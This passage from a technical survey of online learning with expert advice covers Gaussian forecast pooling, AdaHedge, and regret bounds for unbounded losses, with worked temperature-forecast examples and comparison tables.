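The last term is the weighted variance of the experts' means, so the forecast widens when they disagree. If the outcome follows the mixture, this Gaussian has the lowest expected log loss of all Gaussians, but its loss can still be much higher than the mixture's. When the experts' means are −10 and 10 and their weights are equal, its expected loss is 1.6 higher per round.

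The alternative is logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric mean of the densities, rescaled to integrate to one. The exponents of the Gaussians add up to −½ Σ p_i (y − m_i)²/s_i², which is quadratic in y, so the result is again Gaussian, with

1/s² = Σ p_i/s_i²,  m = s² Σ p_i m_i/s_i².

Logarithmic pooling averages the experts' means, counting each in proportion to the expert's weight times its precision 1/s_i². The distance between the means does not affect the combined s. Suppose one expert forecasts 20 °C with s = 1 and another forecasts 24 °C with s = 2, with equal weights. Logarithmic pooling gives a mean of 20.8 °C and s = 1.26, whereas moment matching gives 22 °C and s = 2.55.

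For the experts N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) with equal weights, moment matching gives N(0, 2) and logarithmic pooling N(0, 1). The log losses are:

| Forecast | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert N(−1, 1) | 1.42 | 2.92 | 61.42 |
| Expert N(1, 1) | 1.42 | 0.92 | 41.42 |
| Mixture | 1.42 | 1.49 | 42.11 |
| Moment matching | 1.27 | 1.52 | 26.27 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.92 | 1.42 | 50.92 |

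When the outcome is 10, moment matching does better than either expert because its forecast is wider, while logarithmic pooling does 9.5 worse than the better expert. Logarithmic pooling does best when the outcome lies between the experts' forecasts.

The log loss of the pooled density is the weighted average of the experts' losses minus a constant that doesn't depend on the outcome. For the two experts above, the constant is 0.5. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe logarithmic pooling as the method that guarantees the largest improvement over trusting a randomly chosen expert. This guarantee is relative to the average expert, not the best one. When all experts report the same s, pooling averages their means, and its log loss is a rescaled squared error plus a constant, so the lower bound for squared error carries over. With the same two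 experts and an outcome of M ≥ 1, the pooled forecast loses M − ½ more than the better expert.

Moment matching is close to the best possible single Gaussian when the weights are equal. For experts at −d and d, its loss exceeds the better expert's by at most ½ + ½ ln(1 + d²), whatever the outcome, which is 2.81 for d = 10. With unequal weights, the excess can be much larger. Suppose earlier rounds have cut the weight of N(−1, 1) to 1%, so the matched forecast is N(0.98, 1.04). If the outcome is −51, this forecast loses about 50 more than the expert at −1, while the mixture loses at most ln 100 = 4.6 more. If the experts report different values of s, the matched forecast can be narrower than the widest expert, and its loss can then exceed that expert's by any amount, even with equal weights.

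A learner can still update its weights by Bayes' rule from the experts' densities and convert the mixture to a Gaussian only for the user. The conversion then doesn't affect the weights, but the ln N regret bound applies to the mixture, not to the Gaussian the user sees.

Neither method makes the combined forecast sharper than the sharpest expert, although agreement between independent sources should make it sharper. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2004) studies this for forecasts of categories, such as yes or no. For unbiased, calibrated experts with independent evidence, each weight in the logarithmic pool should be one, with a correction for the background information they share. For experts that repeat each other, the weights should add to one. In one example, two slightly overconfident experts give probabilities of 70% and 80%. The combined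 probability is 76% if their errors are almost perfectly correlated and 88% if they are independent. The right width therefore depends on how the experts' errors are related, which neither formula takes into account.

### Learning the pooling weights

Neyman and Roughgarden ask whether a learner can find good weights for logarithmic pooling from past rounds. Each expert reports a probability for each of K possible outcomes. The learner must fix its weights before it sees the reports, because otherwise it could choose weights that reproduce a quite different way of combining them. The comparator is the best fixed set of pooling weights in hindsight, which is at least as good as the best single expert.

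If an opponent controls both the reports and the outcomes, the learner can fail in the first round. Suppose there are two outcomes and two experts, and the learner gives expert 1 a weight of at least ½. The opponent has expert 1 give the first outcome a probability of e^(−T) and expert 2 give it ½, and then makes it happen. The learner's forecast is a weighted geometric mean, so expert 1's tiny probability pulls it close to zero. The learner loses about T/2 or more, while expert 2 loses only ln 2. The opponent makes expert 2's forecasts perfect from then on, so the learner never catches up.

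Neyman and Roughgarden rule this out by assuming that every expert is *calibrated*. When an expert gives an outcome a probability of 10%, that outcome must occur 10% of the time, and likewise for every other report. In each round, the opponent sees the weights and chooses a joint distribution for all the reports and the outcome that satisfies this condition. The reports and outcome are then drawn at random from that distribution. The opponent still decides how the experts' errors are correlated and which experts know more.

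The learner uses online mirror descent, which takes a gradient step in transformed weights. If g_{t,i} is the derivative of the pooled log loss with respect to expert i's weight, the update is

p_{t+1,i}^(α−1) = p_{t,i}^(α−1) + η g_{t,i} + c,

where α is any number between 0 and ½, and c makes the weights add up to one. Since α − 1 is negative, a positive g_{t,i} lowers the weight. With η of order 1/(√T ln T), the expected regret is at most of order

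N^((3−α)/2) K √T ln T.

The proof uses calibration only to bound the size of the gradients. The derivative g_{t,i} is at most minus the logarithm of the probability that expert i gave to the actual outcome. If a calibrated expert gives an outcome a probability below e^(−ζ), that outcome occurs with probability below e^(−ζ). Summing over the K outcomes, g_{t,i} exceeds ζ with probability at most K e^(−ζ). A similar bound limits negative gradients to about −ζ/p_{t,i}, so they can be large only for experts with small weights. An opponent can exploit this by giving low-weight experts the best information, but their weights rise each time. The proof tracks these increases with a potential function that limits the total damage.

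This rate cannot be improved much within this family of methods. The appendix to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* proves that mirror descent with a constant step size cannot guarantee expected regret below order √T, even when the experts are calibrated.

The calibration assumption excludes biased and overconfident experts. The proof allows approximate calibration, in which an outcome is at most a constant factor more likely than the expert claims, but when a Gaussian forecast is too narrow, this factor grows quickly with the size of the error. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C and the expert reports s = 1/3 °C, errors above 1 °C are about 120 times as common as the expert claims, and errors above 2 °C about 23 million times. Neyman and Roughgarden defend the assumption by arguing that rational Bayesian forecasters are calibrated, and that modern neural networks trained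 on log loss often are too.

### Whether the theorem reaches Gaussian densities

The bound as stated doesn't apply to densities, because it is proportional to the number of possible outcomes, K, and a density has infinitely many. Dividing the range into cells makes K finite but gives a very weak bound. With 800 cells (80 °C in steps of 0.1 °C), two experts and α = 0.4, the constants in the proof bring the bound below 1 per round only after about 300 trillion rounds.

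The calibration step gives a tighter bound for Gaussians than for K separate outcomes. If expert i is calibrated, z = (y − m_i)/s_i has a standard normal distribution. The derivative of the pooled log loss with respect to the expert's weight is z²/2 minus a positive term, so it exceeds ζ with probability at most e^(−ζ), without the factor K. A similar bound limits negative derivatives. The rest of the argument needs only these limits and the convexity of the loss in the weights, which also holds for densities. An extension to calibrated Gaussian experts therefore looks feasible, but Neyman and Roughgarden don't prove one and leave other unbounded losses to future work. Any such result would hold only in expectation and still exclude overconfident experts.

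### Fitting one Gaussian to the outcomes

Online Gaussian density estimation is a related problem in which there are no separate experts and the learner competes with the best fixed Gaussian in hindsight. When the variance is known to be 1, the comparators are the forecasts N(θ, 1) for every fixed θ, and the learner must also forecast some N(m, 1).

Azoury and Warmuth (2001), in *Relative Loss Bounds for On-Line Density Estimation with the Exponential Family*, analyse a learner that forecasts, in round t, the sum of the past outcomes divided by t. This is the running average pulled slightly towards zero. For every sequence of outcomes between −X and X, the regret is at most

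½X²(1 + ln T).

The learner doesn't need to know X, but without a limit on the outcomes an opponent can make the regret arbitrarily large in a single round, as Takimoto and Warmuth, in *The Minimax Strategy for Gaussian Density Estimation*, point out. They find the best possible strategy for a known T. It shrinks the average a little more, and its worst-case regret is

½X²(ln T − ln ln T)

plus a term that is small relative to X². For X = 10 and 1,000 rounds, the first bound is 395 and the best possible value about 270.

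Azoury and Warmuth's proof also bounds the regret by half the sum of y_t²/t, which does not involve X. For independent Gaussian outcomes with mean μ and variance v, the expected regret is therefore at most ½(μ² + v)(1 + ln T), even though the outcomes are unbounded.

Most of the cost for arbitrary outcomes comes from the fixed variance. The previous section's Bayesian mixture over all θ is also a single Gaussian, but its variance can change. With a = 0.01, its regret against every θ between −10 and 10 is at most 6.3 after 1,000 rounds, with no condition on the outcomes. Its first forecast is N(0, 101), and the variance is already close to 2 in the second round. A learner free to use any density can do only slightly better. The asymptotic formula that Takimoto and Warmuth quote for that case,

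½ ln(T/2π) + ln(2X),

gives 5.5, and it requires only that the average outcome lie between −X and X. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (2021) compares arbitrary data with data drawn from one of the Gaussians in the class. For a learner free to use any density, arbitrary data add only about ½ to the regret in one dimension when T is large.

If the variance is also unknown, the guarantees become much weaker. In *On-line estimation with the multivariate Gaussian distribution*, Dasgupta and Hsu study a learner that forecasts a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the past data. Its regret is unbounded if outcomes can be arbitrarily large, and infinite if all outcomes are the same, because the best Gaussian in hindsight then has zero variance and a total loss of minus infinity. They therefore assume that outcomes stay within a known interval, and add an artificial round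 zero that keeps the variance positive.

Even so, the regret can grow in proportion to T. If the first 99 outcomes are 0 and the artificial round contributes a variance of 1, the forecast for round 100 is N(0, 0.01). An outcome of 1 is then ten standard deviations away and adds 50 to the log loss. Repeating this pattern with longer and longer runs of zeros keeps the regret close to linear indefinitely. The regret cannot grow faster than linearly, because each surprising outcome raises the estimated variance, so the next one adds less to the loss. Dasgupta and Hsu also prove that on any single infinite sequence the average regret per round eventually falls to zero or below. If the estimated variance stays above some positive level, the average regret does so at the rate (ln T)/T.

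## Adapting the learning rate to the largest loss seen so far

Under log loss, a learner that forecasts a mixture needs no bound on the losses. For squared error and for general losses, the bounds given so far require the learner to know the range of the losses before the first round, but it can't be sure how large they will get until the last round is over.

Several methods set the learning rate from the losses so far. Their guarantees hold for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, and depend on the largest loss range that occurred instead of the assumed bound B. The range in round t, b_t, is the difference between the largest and smallest expert loss, and b_max is the largest b_t over all T rounds. Until this section turns to squared error, the learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses.

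### Restarting when a loss exceeds the guess

The simplest method is to guess the range of the losses and start again when a loss falls outside it. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2008) describes this as a standard trick that worsens the regret bound only by a constant factor.

Suppose the learner knows T. It sets its guess G to the loss range of the first round and uses η = √(8 ln N / T)/G. When a round's loss range exceeds G, the learner doubles G until it is large enough and starts again with equal weights.

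The constant factor comes from adding up the blocks between restarts. The total regret is at most the sum of the regrets in the blocks, because no single expert can beat the best expert of every block. A block of T_r rounds with guess G has regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηT_rG²/8. Each guess is at least twice the one before, so all the guesses together add up to at most twice the last one, and the last one is below 2b_max. A round that breaks a guess costs at most its own range, and these ranges add up to at most 4b_max. The result is

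regret ≤ 3b_max√(T ln N / 2) + 4b_max,

about three times the bound for a known range.

Squared Gaussian errors cause few restarts. The first squared error is typically about 0.45σ², and the largest in a million rounds is about 25σ². A guess based on one expert's largest loss therefore doubles about six times, mostly in the first hundred rounds. Each restart still discards everything the learner knew about the experts.

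### Replacing the range with observed variances

Hoeffding's lemma assumes the largest possible variance of the losses across the experts, B²/4, in every round, even when the actual variance is smaller. For ten unbiased experts with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the largest squared error in 1,000 rounds is typically 15.8σ², which makes B²/4 about 62σ⁴. The actual variance of the losses, weighted by the learner's weights, averages at most 1.8σ⁴ per round.

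A second-order bound depends on sums of squares that the learner observes. Let v_t be the weighted variance of the experts' losses in round t and V_T the sum of v_1 to v_T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use exponential weights with

η_t = min{ 1/G_{t−1}, 1.07√(ln N / V_{t−1}) },

where G_{t−1} is the smallest power of two that is at least as large as every range so far. They prove, for every sequence of losses,

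regret ≤ 4√(V_T ln N) + 4b_max ln N + 6b_max.

The learner doesn't need to know T or the range in advance, and it never restarts. Outliers barely affect the first term, because a single round with a large range adds only one variance to the sum.

The other two terms arise because the variance argument needs η_t b_t ≤ 1. Under that condition, the average loss exceeds the mix loss by at most (e − 2)η_t v_t. The method therefore caps η_t at 1/G_{t−1}, which sets a minimum for the (ln N)/η part of the regret. When a round's range passes the next power of two, the condition can fail, and the proof then adds that range, rounded up to a power of two, to the regret bound. Each added amount is at least twice the one before and the last is at most 2b_max, so they sum to at most 4b_max.

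The same paper has another algorithm, which multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss instead of an exponential. Its regret against an expert depends on that expert's own squared losses. If they add up to at most a known Q, and M is the largest absolute loss of any expert, the regret is at most

2√(Q ln N) + 12M(1 + ln N),

and the learner doesn't need to know M. Squared Gaussian errors have an average square of 3σ⁴, so Q is about 3,000σ⁴ after 1,000 rounds. With ten experts and M = 11.5σ², the typical largest loss for 1,000 errors, the first term is 166σ² and the second 456σ². The second term looks like a minor correction, but the first overtakes it only after about 15,000 rounds.

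### AdaHedge

The textbook choice of η balances (ln N)/η against an upper bound on the total amount by which the average loss exceeds the mix loss. But the learner can compute that total as it goes along. De Rooij and colleagues call the excess in one round the mixability gap, δ_t. Their algorithm, AdaHedge, adds up the gaps so far, Δ_{t−1} = δ_1 + … + δ_{t−1}, and sets

η_t = (ln N)/Δ_{t−1}.

In the three days of temperature forecasts from the first section, the losses on day 1 were 1 and 9. There are no earlier gaps, so η is infinite, the weights are equal and the mix loss is the smaller loss. The average loss is 5, so the gap is 4 and the next learning rate is (ln 2)/4 = 0.173. This gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on day 2, when the gap is 0.014. On day 3 the weights are 0.77 and 0.23. The average losses over the three days add up to 7.87, compared with 8.68 for η = 0.1. If the forecasts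 were in Fahrenheit, every loss and gap would be multiplied by 3.24 and every learning rate divided by 3.24, so the weights would be the same.

The proof has two steps. Since η_t never rises, the total mix loss is at most what it would have been with the final learning rate from the start. That is at most L* + (ln N)/η_T = L* + Δ_{T−1}, where L* is the best expert's total loss. The gaps add another Δ_T, so

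regret ≤ 2Δ_T.

The second step bounds Δ_T. In round t, the square of the accumulated gap grows by 2δ_tΔ_{t−1} + δ_t², which equals 2(ln N)δ_t/η_t + δ_t². De Rooij and colleagues prove that δ_t/η_t ≤ v_t/2 + b_max δ_t/3, and no gap exceeds b_max. Adding up the rounds gives

Δ_T² ≤ V_T ln N + b_max(1 + ⅔ ln N)Δ_T,

and solving for Δ_T gives

regret ≤ 2√(V_T ln N) + b_max(4/3 ln N + 2).

For the ten independent experts above, this is about 209σ² after 1,000 rounds. Exponential weights with a fixed learning rate, and with the range of 15.8σ² known in advance, have a bound of 536σ².

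V_T depends on the learner's own weights, so de Rooij and colleagues also give a version that depends only on the losses. Let L̃ be the best expert's total loss minus the sum of the smallest losses in each round. Then

regret ≤ 2√(L̃(b_max − L̃/T) ln N) + b_max(16/3 ln N + 2).

An outlier permanently lowers AdaHedge's learning rate η. In an example with the experts from the second section, one is 1 °C too warm every day and the other 2 °C, until a weather front on day 21 makes the better one 10 °C too warm. By day 20, η has settled at 0.36, and the gap of 36 on day 21 lowers it to 0.018. The lower η helps at first, because AdaHedge uses it to recompute all the weights from the total losses. On day 22 the better expert therefore still has 34% of the weight, compared with 1% under a fixed η of 1/8. After that, the learner moves its weight back to that expert only slowly.

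A low learning rate can also lead to an even lower one, because it keeps the weights close to equal, which makes later gaps larger. De Rooij and colleagues show this with two experts over 1,000 rounds. One expert loses 1 in each of the first two rounds, and after that they take turns losing 1. Always following the expert with the smallest total loss gives a regret of ½, because the leader never changes, while AdaHedge's regret keeps growing.

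The FlipFlop algorithm alternates between following the leader and AdaHedge, and switches when one's accumulated gap grows too large relative to the other's. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of following the leader, plus 4.64b_max. It also has a second bound like AdaHedge's, but with larger constants. For ten experts, the part of this second bound proportional to b_max is about 101b_max. If b_max is 11.5σ², this part is 1,163σ², which is more than the best expert's expected total loss over 1,000 rounds.

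### Shrinking large losses

A learner can also keep an algorithm that requires a known range and change its inputs. *Artificial Constraints and Lipschitz Hints for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Cutkosky, 2019) does this for a general problem in which the learner picks a point each round and then receives a gradient. Moulin and colleagues write out the case of experts, where the point is the list of weights and the gradient is the list of losses.

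Let λ_t be the largest absolute loss of any expert up to round t. Before round t, the learner sets the algorithm's bound on absolute losses to λ_{t−1}. If a loss exceeds this bound, the learner multiplies all of that round's losses by λ_{t−1}/λ_t before passing them to the algorithm. For example, if the largest absolute loss so far is 4 and the next round's losses are 10 and 6, the algorithm receives 4 and 2.4. The losses it receives therefore stay within the bound, and its weights can't change too much in response.

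The learner's real loss exceeds the loss that the algorithm sees by at most

λ_t(1 − λ_{t−1}/λ_t) = λ_t − λ_{t−1}.

In the example, the extra loss is at most 6. If the record later rises from 10 to 12, that adds at most another 2. Over all rounds, these increases add up to λ_T, the largest loss. For non-negative losses, the regret is therefore at most the algorithm's bound for losses with range λ_T, plus λ_T. The best expert adds nothing further, because its real loss is at least as large as its reported loss. If losses can have either sign, the extra regret is at most 2λ_T. Shrinking also keeps the weights that restarting would discard.

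In Cutkosky's general problem, the extra regret is λ_T times the size of the largest point the learner ever chose. Expert weights add up to one, which limits that size. Regression coefficients have no such limit, so a learner that competes with every linear combination of the experts could incur very large extra regret. Cutkosky therefore imposes an artificial limit of about √T on the size of the coefficients. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret against a coefficient vector of length u is then at most of order λ_T u³ + λ_T(u + 1)√T, and the learner doesn't need to know λ_T or u. The cubic term grows quickly with u, but earlier lower bounds show that if the regret may grow only in proportion to u, some sequences force a penalty exponential in T.

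### Why the largest loss stays in every bound

All these bounds contain a multiple of the largest loss or range, and no algorithm can avoid such a term. Suppose every loss is zero until some round, when the expert with the least weight loses nothing and every other expert loses b. The smallest weight is at most 1/N, so the learner loses at least (1 − 1/N)b, while the best expert loses nothing. If all later losses are zero, b_max = b and the regret is at least (1 − 1/N)b_max.

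Under squared error the learner can hedge by forecasting between the experts, but a large loss can still cause regret. In the third section's construction, the outcome equals whichever of two forecasts is farther from the learner's, so the regret in a single round is at least a quarter of the largest loss.

In the weather front example, the variance term in AdaHedge's bound is too small to bound the regret by itself. On day 21 nearly all the weight is on the expert that had done better until then, so the variance of the losses under the weights is almost zero, even though one expert loses 100 and the other 4. After that day the variance term, 2√(V_T ln N), is 3.7, but the regret is 38.5 because the other expert now has the smaller total loss. The bound holds only because it also includes the b_max term, which is 281.

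For Gaussian errors, the largest loss grows roughly like ln T, so a term of this size soon becomes small compared with √T. With heavier-tailed errors, that term can dominate the bound.

### Adding noise in proportion to the losses so far

V'yugin's lower bound in the third section applies when losses can be much larger than all earlier ones. V'yugin also has an algorithm for games without such jumps. It adds random noise to each expert's total loss and then chooses the expert with the lowest result. The noise stops an opponent from predicting the learner's choice.

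*Prediction with Expert Advice by Following the Perturbed Leader for General Weights* (Hutter and Poland, 2004) analyses this approach for losses between 0 and 1. It compares the learner with a fictitious one that uses the same noise but already knows the current round's losses. The fictitious learner does nearly as well as the best expert, and its regret grows with the size of the noise. The real learner usually picks the same expert as the fictitious one, because one round's losses rarely change the leader if the noise is much larger than they are. More noise therefore raises the bound on the fictitious learner's regret but lowers the bound on the difference between the two learners.

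Without a limit on the losses, the noise has to grow with them. V'yugin scales it with the volume of the game so far, v_{t−1}, which adds up the largest absolute loss of each round. In round t, the learner draws an independent random number ξ_i for each expert from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and follows the expert with the smallest

L_{t−1,i} − μ_t v_{t−1} ξ_i.

Here L_{t−1,i} is expert i's total loss through round t−1, and μ_t is proportional to √γ(t). With ten experts, μ_t can be about 1.35√γ(t). The forecaster must know the function γ in advance, and γ must never increase and must be at least as large as the latest round's share of the volume.

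V'yugin's Theorem 1 says that for non-negative losses and any ε > 0, with a parameter of the algorithm set to match ε, the expected regret is at most

2√((2 + ε)(1 + ln N)) × Σ_t √γ(t) (v_t − v_{t−1}).

If losses can be negative as well as positive, the constant under the root is 6 instead of 2. If γ(t) tends to zero and the volume grows without limit, the regret becomes negligible relative to the volume. The theorem assumes that the losses don't depend on the learner's random choices, but V'yugin also proves a version without this assumption.

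The result covers losses that grow like any power t^a, provided the volume grows at least slightly faster than t^a. An earlier algorithm by Poland and Hutter needed a known limit on each round's losses and worked for limits growing like t^(1/16).

AdaHedge gives the same kind of guarantee without needing γ as an input. V'yugin had left open whether an algorithm could do this. In AdaHedge's bound, L̃ is at most 2v_T and b_max is at most twice the largest absolute loss. The regret divided by the volume therefore tends to zero whenever the largest loss becomes negligible relative to the volume, which happens when γ(t) tends to zero and the volume grows without limit.

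### Unbounded losses when the best expert changes

AdaHedge competes with a single expert over all the rounds. *Online Aggregation of Unbounded Losses Using Shifting Experts with Confidence* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2018) combines it with fixed share. In round t, the combined method divides a fraction 1/t of the weight equally among the experts.

Each expert also reports a confidence between 0 and 1. Before forecasting, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by its confidence and rescales the results. The weight update multiplies the difference between the expert's loss and the learner's by the same confidence, so an expert with confidence 0 has no effect on the forecast and its loss in that round doesn't affect its weight.

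The comparator is a sequence of experts that switches k times. For three or more experts, the regret is at most

½K√(ln N (b_1² + … + b_T²)) + K(⅔ ln N + 1)b_max, with K = (k + 2)(ln T + 1).

As with AdaHedge, the learner needs no bound on the losses, which may also be negative. AdaHedge's regret is at most 2Δ_T, while this method's regret is at most KΔ_T. With 1,000 rounds and three switches, K is 39.5. For ten experts and b_max = 11.5σ², the second term of the regret bound is then about 1,150σ², which is more than the best single expert's total loss of about 1,000σ². For Gaussian errors, the guarantee is therefore not useful until the sequence is much longer.

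In practice the method did better than its bound suggests. V'yugin and Trunov first tested it on three artificial experts whose losses were signed and unbounded, with standard Gaussian noise added. It was no worse than AdaHedge and performed better after some time.

They then forecast hourly electricity demand one hour ahead for one of the 20 zones in the data from a 2012 forecasting competition, which run from January 2004 to June 2008. They used 37 experts. Thirty-two were linear regressions, each for one combination of season, time of day, and working day or weekend. Four more covered one season each, and the last was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that was always active. The confidence of each of the other 36 experts fell gradually from 1 to 0 at the edges of its period.

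The mixture with gradual confidences had lower absolute error than a version in which experts were either on or off, and both had lower absolute error than the random forest. Both mixtures used the same adaptive learning rate, so the experiment shows the value of gradual confidence but not how much the adaptation to unbounded losses contributed.

### Squared error without a known range

The methods described so far work for any loss, so their bounds generally grow like √T over T rounds. Because squared error is curved, a known limit D on the errors gives a regret of at most 2D² ln N for any number of rounds. The algorithm in *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss* replaces D with a running bound, and its regret bound still doesn't depend on T.

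1. The experts announce their forecasts. B_t is the running bound from the previous round or the distance between the two most extreme forecasts, whichever is larger.
2. The learner sets η_t = 1/(2B_t²), computes exponential weights from the experts' total losses and forecasts the weighted average.
3. The outcome arrives. If some expert's error exceeds B_t, the new running bound, B_t⁺, is √2 times the largest error. Otherwise B_t⁺ = B_t.

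In the temperature example, the forecasts on day 1 are 19 °C and 21 °C, so B_1 = 2 and η_1 = 1/8. The outcome is 18 °C and the larger error is 3, so the running bound rises to 3√2 ≈ 4.24 and the learning rate falls to 1/36. No error exceeds the bound on the next two days. Over the three days, the learner's losses are 4, 0.31 and 1.83, and its regret is 4.1.

The difficult rounds in the proof are those in which an error exceeds B_t, because the learning rate is then too high for exp-concavity and the average forecast's loss may exceed the mix loss. The proof therefore replaces the outcome y_t with y′, the point closest to y_t in the interval of all points within B_t of every forecast. This interval contains all the forecasts, because no two of them are more than B_t apart. The learner never computes y′.

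If the outcome were y′, no error would exceed B_t, so the learner's loss would be at most the mix loss. Since y′ is at least as close as y_t to every forecast, the mix loss for y′ is at most the mix loss for y_t. If y_t was already inside the interval, then y′ = y_t, and the learner's real loss is at most the real mix loss.

If the outcome was outside, some expert's error exceeded B_t. The largest expert loss in that round is then more than B_t², and step 3 sets (B_t⁺)² to twice that loss. Hence (B_t⁺)² − B_t² is more than the largest expert loss. The learner's forecast is an average of the experts' forecasts, so its loss is no larger than that either. In every round,

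learner's loss ≤ mix loss + (B_t⁺)² − B_t².

Since B_{t+1} is at least B_t⁺, the differences add up to at most (B_T⁺)². The learning rates never rise, so as with AdaHedge the total mix loss is at most L* + (ln N)/η_T = L* + 2B_T² ln N. Together,

regret ≤ (2 ln N + 1)(B_T⁺)².

Two forecasts can be at most twice the largest error apart, because both errors are measured from the same outcome. The running bound is therefore at most twice the largest error, and

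regret ≤ 4(2 ln N + 1) × (largest loss of any expert in any round).

The factor is 4 because two experts can miss by the same large amount on opposite sides of the outcome. If the experts' forecasts never differ from each other by more than √2 times the largest error, the factor is 2. The lower bound of Haussler and colleagues, ½ ln N for losses between 0 and 1, shows that with many experts no algorithm can bring the factor in front of ln N below ½. The factor here is 8, so a better algorithm might exist.

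The paper proves its theorem in any Hilbert space (roughly, any space with ordinary geometry), so a forecast can be a whole function. CRPS is a squared distance between two functions, so the same algorithm applies to it. The forecast is the mixture of the experts' distributions, and the algorithm doesn't need an interval that contains the outcomes. Suppose ten experts report an honest s = σ and their largest error in 1,000 rounds is 3.4σ. The largest CRPS is then 2.83σ and the regret is at most 63σ, compared with an expected total CRPS of 564σ for an honest expert.

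### The bounds for Gaussian errors

The table compares the bounds for squared error with ten experts, in units of σ². When the experts make nearly the same errors, the largest loss is typically 11.5σ² for 1,000 rounds and 24.6σ² for a million.

| Method | What the learner must know | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, general bound | T and the loss range | 390 | 26,400 |
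| Restarting with a doubled guess | T | 1,220 | 79,300 |
| AdaHedge | nothing | 475 | 15,100 |
| V'yugin's perturbed leader | γ(t) | 1,040 | 50,900 |
| Squared error, η = 1/(2D²) | largest error D | 53 | 113 |
| Squared error, running bound | nothing | 258 | 552 |
| *Best expert's total loss, for comparison* | | *about 1,000* | *about 1,000,000* |

The AdaHedge row uses the version of the bound that depends only on the losses, with L̃ set to its least favourable value, the best expert's total loss. The perturbed leader row is based on the assumption that each round adds σ² to the volume.

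With the running bound, the learner's root mean squared error over 1,000 rounds is at most 12% higher than the best expert's. The regret bound is almost five times the one for a known D, but a learner rarely knows the largest error in advance, so a fairer comparison is with a learner that knows σ. That learner can choose D so that all the errors stay below it with probability 99%, and the method from the third section then gives a regret bound of 127σ², about half as large as with the running bound. However, the 127σ² bound fails if the errors are larger than Gaussian ones. The running bound doesn't assume Gaussian errors, and if one error is far larger than expected, its regret bound increases in proportion to the square of that error.

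The figures also depend on how correlated the experts' errors are. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 10,000 losses is typically 15.8σ², and the running-bound guarantee is 354σ² instead of 258σ².

One bad expert can raise the bound much more, because the bound uses the largest loss of any expert, including those the learner stopped following long ago. If one of the ten has errors three times as large as the others, the largest loss is typically about nine times as large, and the guarantee rises to about 2,300σ², more than twice the best expert's total loss. That expert also keeps the learning rate low, so the learner takes longer to tell the good experts apart. It therefore makes sense to drop experts that are clearly worse than the rest before using a method of this kind.

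## Bounding a moment of the loss instead of the loss itself

The guarantees of range-adaptive methods include a multiple of the largest loss, so one faulty forecast can make them useless for a whole sequence. Two lines of work instead bound an average of the squared losses, but each averages over something different.

Alquier requires the squares of the experts' losses, weighted by the learner's starting weights, to average at most L² in every round. Moulin and colleagues average over the noise instead, requiring the expected square of each expert's loss, given the past, to be at most θ. The loss that then occurs can have any size. If the loss is the squared error and the errors are Gaussian, the second condition holds, with θ = 3σ⁴ for an unbiased expert with standard deviation σ, but the first does not.

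### Averaging over the experts

In the optimisation problem that exponential weights solve, the penalty for moving away from the starting weights π_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by η. Alquier replaces this divergence with another measure of distance, the χ²-divergence Σ p_i²/π_i − 1. With L_{t−1,i} for expert i's total loss before round t, the learner minimises

Σ_i p_i L_{t−1,i} + (1/η)(Σ_i p_i²/π_i − 1)

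over all weights that add up to one. Setting the derivatives equal to a common constant λ/η gives

p_{t,i} = π_i max(0, (λ − η L_{t−1,i})/2),

where λ makes the weights add up to one. The weights now fall in a straight line as losses accumulate, and they can reach zero. In the temperature example, where the losses on day 1 were 1 and 9, η = 0.1 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.69 and 0.31 under exponential weights. Expert B would lose all its weight once it was 40 behind and would regain some as soon as the gap narrowed.

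The regret proof compares the learner with a fictitious one that already uses the next round's weights. The fictitious learner's total loss is at most that of any fixed weights plus their penalty. It remains to limit how much better it does in a single round. As long as every expert has positive weight, the update lowers expert i's weight by (η/2)π_i(l_{t,i} − l̄_t), where l̄_t is the average loss under the starting weights. The two learners' losses therefore differ by

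(η/2) Σ_i π_i (l_{t,i} − l̄_t)² ≤ (η/2) Σ_i π_i l_{t,i}² ≤ ηL²/2.

Alquier proves the same limit when some weights are zero. For a comparator that puts all its weight on expert i, the χ²-divergence is 1/π_i − 1, so

regret against expert i ≤ ηL²T/2 + (1/π_i − 1)/η.

The bound for exponential weights has ln(1/π_i) where the χ² bound has 1/π_i − 1. With equal starting weights, these terms are 2.3 and 9 for ten experts, and 6.9 and 999 for a thousand. With the best η, the χ² bound is L√(2(N − 1)T), which grows as √N rather than √(ln N).

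For a finite pool of experts, bounding the weighted average of the squared losses still bounds every loss. If that average is at most L², the loss of expert i, who has weight π_i, is at most L/√π_i, or L√N when all N experts have equal weights. With Gaussian outcomes, the squared errors eventually exceed any such limit.

The condition is useful when the pool is infinite. Suppose the experts are all the constant forecasts on the real line, scored by squared error. No single bound covers all their losses, whatever the outcome, but the average of the squared losses is finite if the starting weights fall off quickly enough. Alquier treats this case for outcomes that stay below some unknown constant. The regret against a constant forecast m is then of order T^(2/3), multiplied by a power of 1 + |m|. The starting distribution in the appendix, a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom,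 fails the condition because its fourth moment is infinite, but five degrees of freedom are enough. The rate improves to √(T ln T) if the learner runs exponential weights on the interval [−k, k] for every whole number k and combines the results with χ² weights, provided the starting weights fall off quickly enough in k.

Alquier's proof also gives a bound for Gaussian errors, though the paper does not state it. The proof treats each round separately, so the term ηL²T/2 can be replaced by η/2 times the sum of the observed averaged squared losses. For unbiased Gaussian experts, the expected value of that sum is 3σ⁴T. A learner that knows σ and T can then choose η so that its expected regret is at most √(6(N − 1)T) σ². With 1,000 rounds, this bound is 232σ² for ten experts. For a thousand experts it is 2,450σ², which is more than the best expert's total loss.

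A referee asked Alquier whether a learner could handle unbounded losses and still have the regret bound of exponential weights, with its ln N dependence. Alquier knew of no answer, but a learner can do this under the condition on the noise.

### How large the largest loss can get

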